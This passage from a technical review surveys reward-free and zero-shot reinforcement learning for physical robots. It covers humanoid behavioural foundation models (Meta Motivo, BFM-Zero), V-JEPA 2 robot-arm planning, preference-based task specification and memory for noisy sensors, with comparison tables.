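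The policies then controlled a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot with 12 joints, without further training. A joystick set a reward that combined speed, body angle and height. The robot could walk forwards with its body pitched at 15 degrees and turn with its body at a height of 0.32 metres. The hardware tests are demonstrations without success rates, so the numerical comparisons with other methods come only from simulation.

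### Humanoids that learn from human movement

Exploring with a humanoid is much harder because it has more joints and falls easily. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) argue in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* that undirected exploration is unlikely to produce useful data for such a body. They also report that forward-backward (FB) representations trained offline on data with poor coverage tend to collapse to a few policies that do badly on the tasks people care about.

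Meta Motivo learns partly from AMASS, a large collection of human motion capture. These recordings contain body positions but neither actions nor rewards, so the model cannot learn from them how to move its joints. It learns that by acting in a simulator, and uses the recordings to determine which behaviour is worth learning.

The link between the two is the task vector. Averaging the B vectors of the states in a recorded clip gives a task vector z for that clip. A separate network, the discriminator, receives a state and a task vector and estimates the probability D that the pair came from the human recordings and not from the model's own behaviour. The policy earns an extra reward of

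log [D / (1 − D)],

which is 1.39 when D is 0.8 and −1.39 when D is 0.2. Training maximises the usual FB Q-value plus a multiple of the value of this extra reward, so each policy learns to pursue its task in a human-like way. The human data also affect which tasks the model practises, since some of the training task vectors come from recorded clips.

Meta Motivo could imitate movements, reach poses and maximise new rewards, and it was competitive with methods trained for one kind of task. It controls a simulated character only. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, brought the approach to a physical humanoid, the Unitree G1, which has 29 joints. They used 40 human motion recordings, each several minutes long, and thousands of simulated robots in parallel. Three additions helped the policy survive the move to hardware:

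- Training varied the robot's masses, friction and joint positions and added pushes and sensor noise.
- The policy received a history of recent observations, from which it could work out how the body was responding.
- Penalties discouraged movements that might damage the robot, such as pushing a joint to its limit.

They measured how much these additions hurt performance by comparing the deployable model in simulation with an idealised one, which received the full state and trained and ran under fixed physics. The deployable model was 2 per cent worse at imitating movements, 11 per cent worse at reaching poses and 26 per cent worse at maximising rewards, so rewards are the least robust of the three ways to instruct it. Part of the problem is that the task vector is computed from a random sample of labelled states. For a reward for zero speed, some samples gave very poor policies.

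On the real G1, one model followed dances and fighting moves, reached poses, sat, crouched and walked at requested speeds. After people pushed the robot or pulled it to the ground, it recovered and returned to its pose. Most of this evidence is again qualitative, but one test measured an improvement. Standing on one leg with an extra 4 kilograms on its torso, the robot lost its balance within 5 seconds. After a search for a better task vector, with no change to the network, it stood for over 15 seconds.

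Li and colleagues note that the range and quality of the behaviour depend on the motions used in training. There is no reason to expect a humanoid trained on walking, dancing and fighting to be good at moving in ways that people do not.

### Robot arms and recorded human operators

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) first trains a model to encode ordinary video. It then trains a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict how the encoded image changes after each movement of a robot arm. This network learns from a fixed set of less than 62 hours of real video from DROID, a collection of short clips in which people operate a robot arm remotely. The 23,000 clips include failures, and the training uses no information about tasks or success.

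The system carries out a task by planning towards an image of the goal, much as PLDM does. Its tests used robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID. The baseline was Octo, a policy pre-trained by imitation on over a million robot trajectories and then trained further on all of DROID. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
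|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Move while holding a cup | 75 | 15 |
| Move while holding a box | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up and place a box | 65 | 10 |

This is good evidence that reward-free recordings can support useful behaviour in a new place, but the system had help with picking and placing. The researchers supplied two intermediate images, one showing the object in the gripper and one showing it near its destination, which in effect divided the task into steps. This may be why the arm placed the box far more often than it succeeded in the separate grasping test.

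The robot's base is often outside the picture, so the model has to infer which way a command to go left will move the arm. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Planning each action also took 16 seconds.

The data include failures but are not aimless, because they record human operators who were trying to do things. The table compares the systems and includes the office robot for reference.

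| Study | Reward-free data? | Non-expert data? | Offline? | Physical robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes, in the recordings | Yes, though the arm data come from trained agents with added noise | Pre-training only | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Yes, apart from a reward for natural movement | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tirinzoni and colleagues, Meta Motivo | Yes | No, competent human movement | No | No |
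| Li and colleagues, BFM-Zero | Yes, apart from safety penalties | No, competent human movement | No | Yes |
| *V-JEPA 2*, robot-arm model | Yes | Partly, human operators with failures included | Yes | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, office robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the office robot meets all four conditions. However, it could already walk, and its random commands just set its speed and direction. Its tasks were also limited to reaching places.

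### Telling a robot what is wanted

In a simulator, a line of code can compute the reward from the exact state, but on a real robot, somebody has to specify the task another way. An image of the goal works for placing a cup, but not for walking smoothly.

People often find it easier to compare two recordings than to score one. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, a 2026 paper, uses such comparisons to specify tasks for an FB model trained on reward-free data. The obvious method, fitting a reward function to the comparisons and computing the task vector from it, worked badly with few comparisons. On two Walker tasks, the fitted rewards bunched together in the middle of the range, and the resulting policies earned much less reward than policies based on the true rewards.

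The alternative skips the reward function. It summarises each recorded segment by the average of its B vectors, written b, and searches for the task vector z that best explains the choices. The model assumes that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 with probability

exp(z · b₁) / [exp(z · b₁) + exp(z · b₂)].

Suppose b₁ is (1, 0), b₂ is (0, 1), and the person prefers segment 1. The task vector (1, 0) gives that choice a probability of 73 per cent, while (0.71, −0.71) explains it better, with a probability of 80 per cent. There is a single best z, and finding it means fitting only as many numbers as z has, typically a few hundred at most, which is far fewer than the parameters of a reward network.

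Pre-training is not tailored to the eventual task, so the task vector that the search finds can lie far from the b vectors of the compared segments. The full method therefore also adjusts F and B using the comparisons, which requires some extra training for each task. In simulated locomotion, navigation and manipulation, it did better than earlier preference-based methods, often with far fewer comparisons, and it still worked when some comparisons were labelled wrongly. But comparisons, like relabelling, cannot add behaviour that is missing from the data.

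Another approach is to train a general model to score a robot's progress from video, then use the scores as rewards to relabel the data. *Robometer* (2026) applies this to a small robot arm, using implicit Q-learning on a mixture of expert and poor demonstrations of two tasks. *Dream2Reward* (2026) labels every transition in 100 real trajectories for each of four tabletop tasks, including the robot's own successful and failed attempts. Both use flawed data, but alongside good demonstrations. In *Dream2Reward*, the starting policy had also already been trained on DROID and 50 human demonstrations of the task.

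A learned reward can be wrong, and that is hard to detect from recordings. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (November 2026) compared reward models' offline scores with the success of reinforcement learning on a real robot, across 15 combinations of reward and task. The offline scores identified a clearly broken reward, but a higher score did not reliably mean a better policy. Training a reward model on more examples of failure did not always improve it either, but the models with more data also trained for longer, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

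### When the sensors miss something

Most of the benchmarks give the agent the complete state, including every joint's exact angle and speed, but real sensors are noisy and sometimes drop out. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) shows that faulty observations harm an FB model in two ways. When F and the policy receive them, the agent misjudges its situation and chooses bad actions. When B receives them, the task vector is wrong, so the agent pursues the wrong task even if its control is perfect.

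The remedy is to give F, B and the policy each a memory, a small recurrent network that summarises the last 32 observations and actions. It is hard to estimate a joint's speed from a single noisy reading of its angle, for instance, but a series of readings can be enough to estimate both angle and speed. A simpler alternative feeds the last four observations and actions directly into the networks. The tests used ExORL's environments, with random noise added to the state or the state blanked out at 20 per cent of steps ("flickering"). The last column shows results for FB with the exact state.

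| Body and fault | FB | FB, last four steps | FB with memory | FB, exact state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, noisy | 339 | 427 | 434 | 637 |
| Walker, flickering | 76 | 519 | 511 | 637 |
| Quadruped, noisy | 155 | 522 | 711 | 729 |
| Quadruped, flickering | 117 | 345 | 673 | 729 |
| Cheetah, noisy | 213 | 116 | 150 | 474 |
| Cheetah, flickering | 182 | 109 | 173 | 474 |

Memory restored almost all of the lost performance on the Quadruped and helped a lot on the Walker. It did not help on the Cheetah, where ordinary FB scored slightly higher with both faults.

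Memory also helps when the body changes. Jeen and colleagues trained models on bodies with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping, without telling the agent which it had. On bodies with twice the usual values, outside the training range, FB with memory averaged 589 across the three environments, compared with 339 for FB alone. At the usual values, which lie between the two training settings, memory improved only the Quadruped's score.

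These gains came from RND recordings, the most varied in ExORL. Jeen and colleagues expect their method to struggle on data from a robot with limited freedom of movement, because such recordings may not show how the body responds. BFM-Zero avoids part of this problem by limiting its policy's inputs to what the real robot can sense, but its value networks train on the simulator's full state, which logs from a physical robot don't contain.
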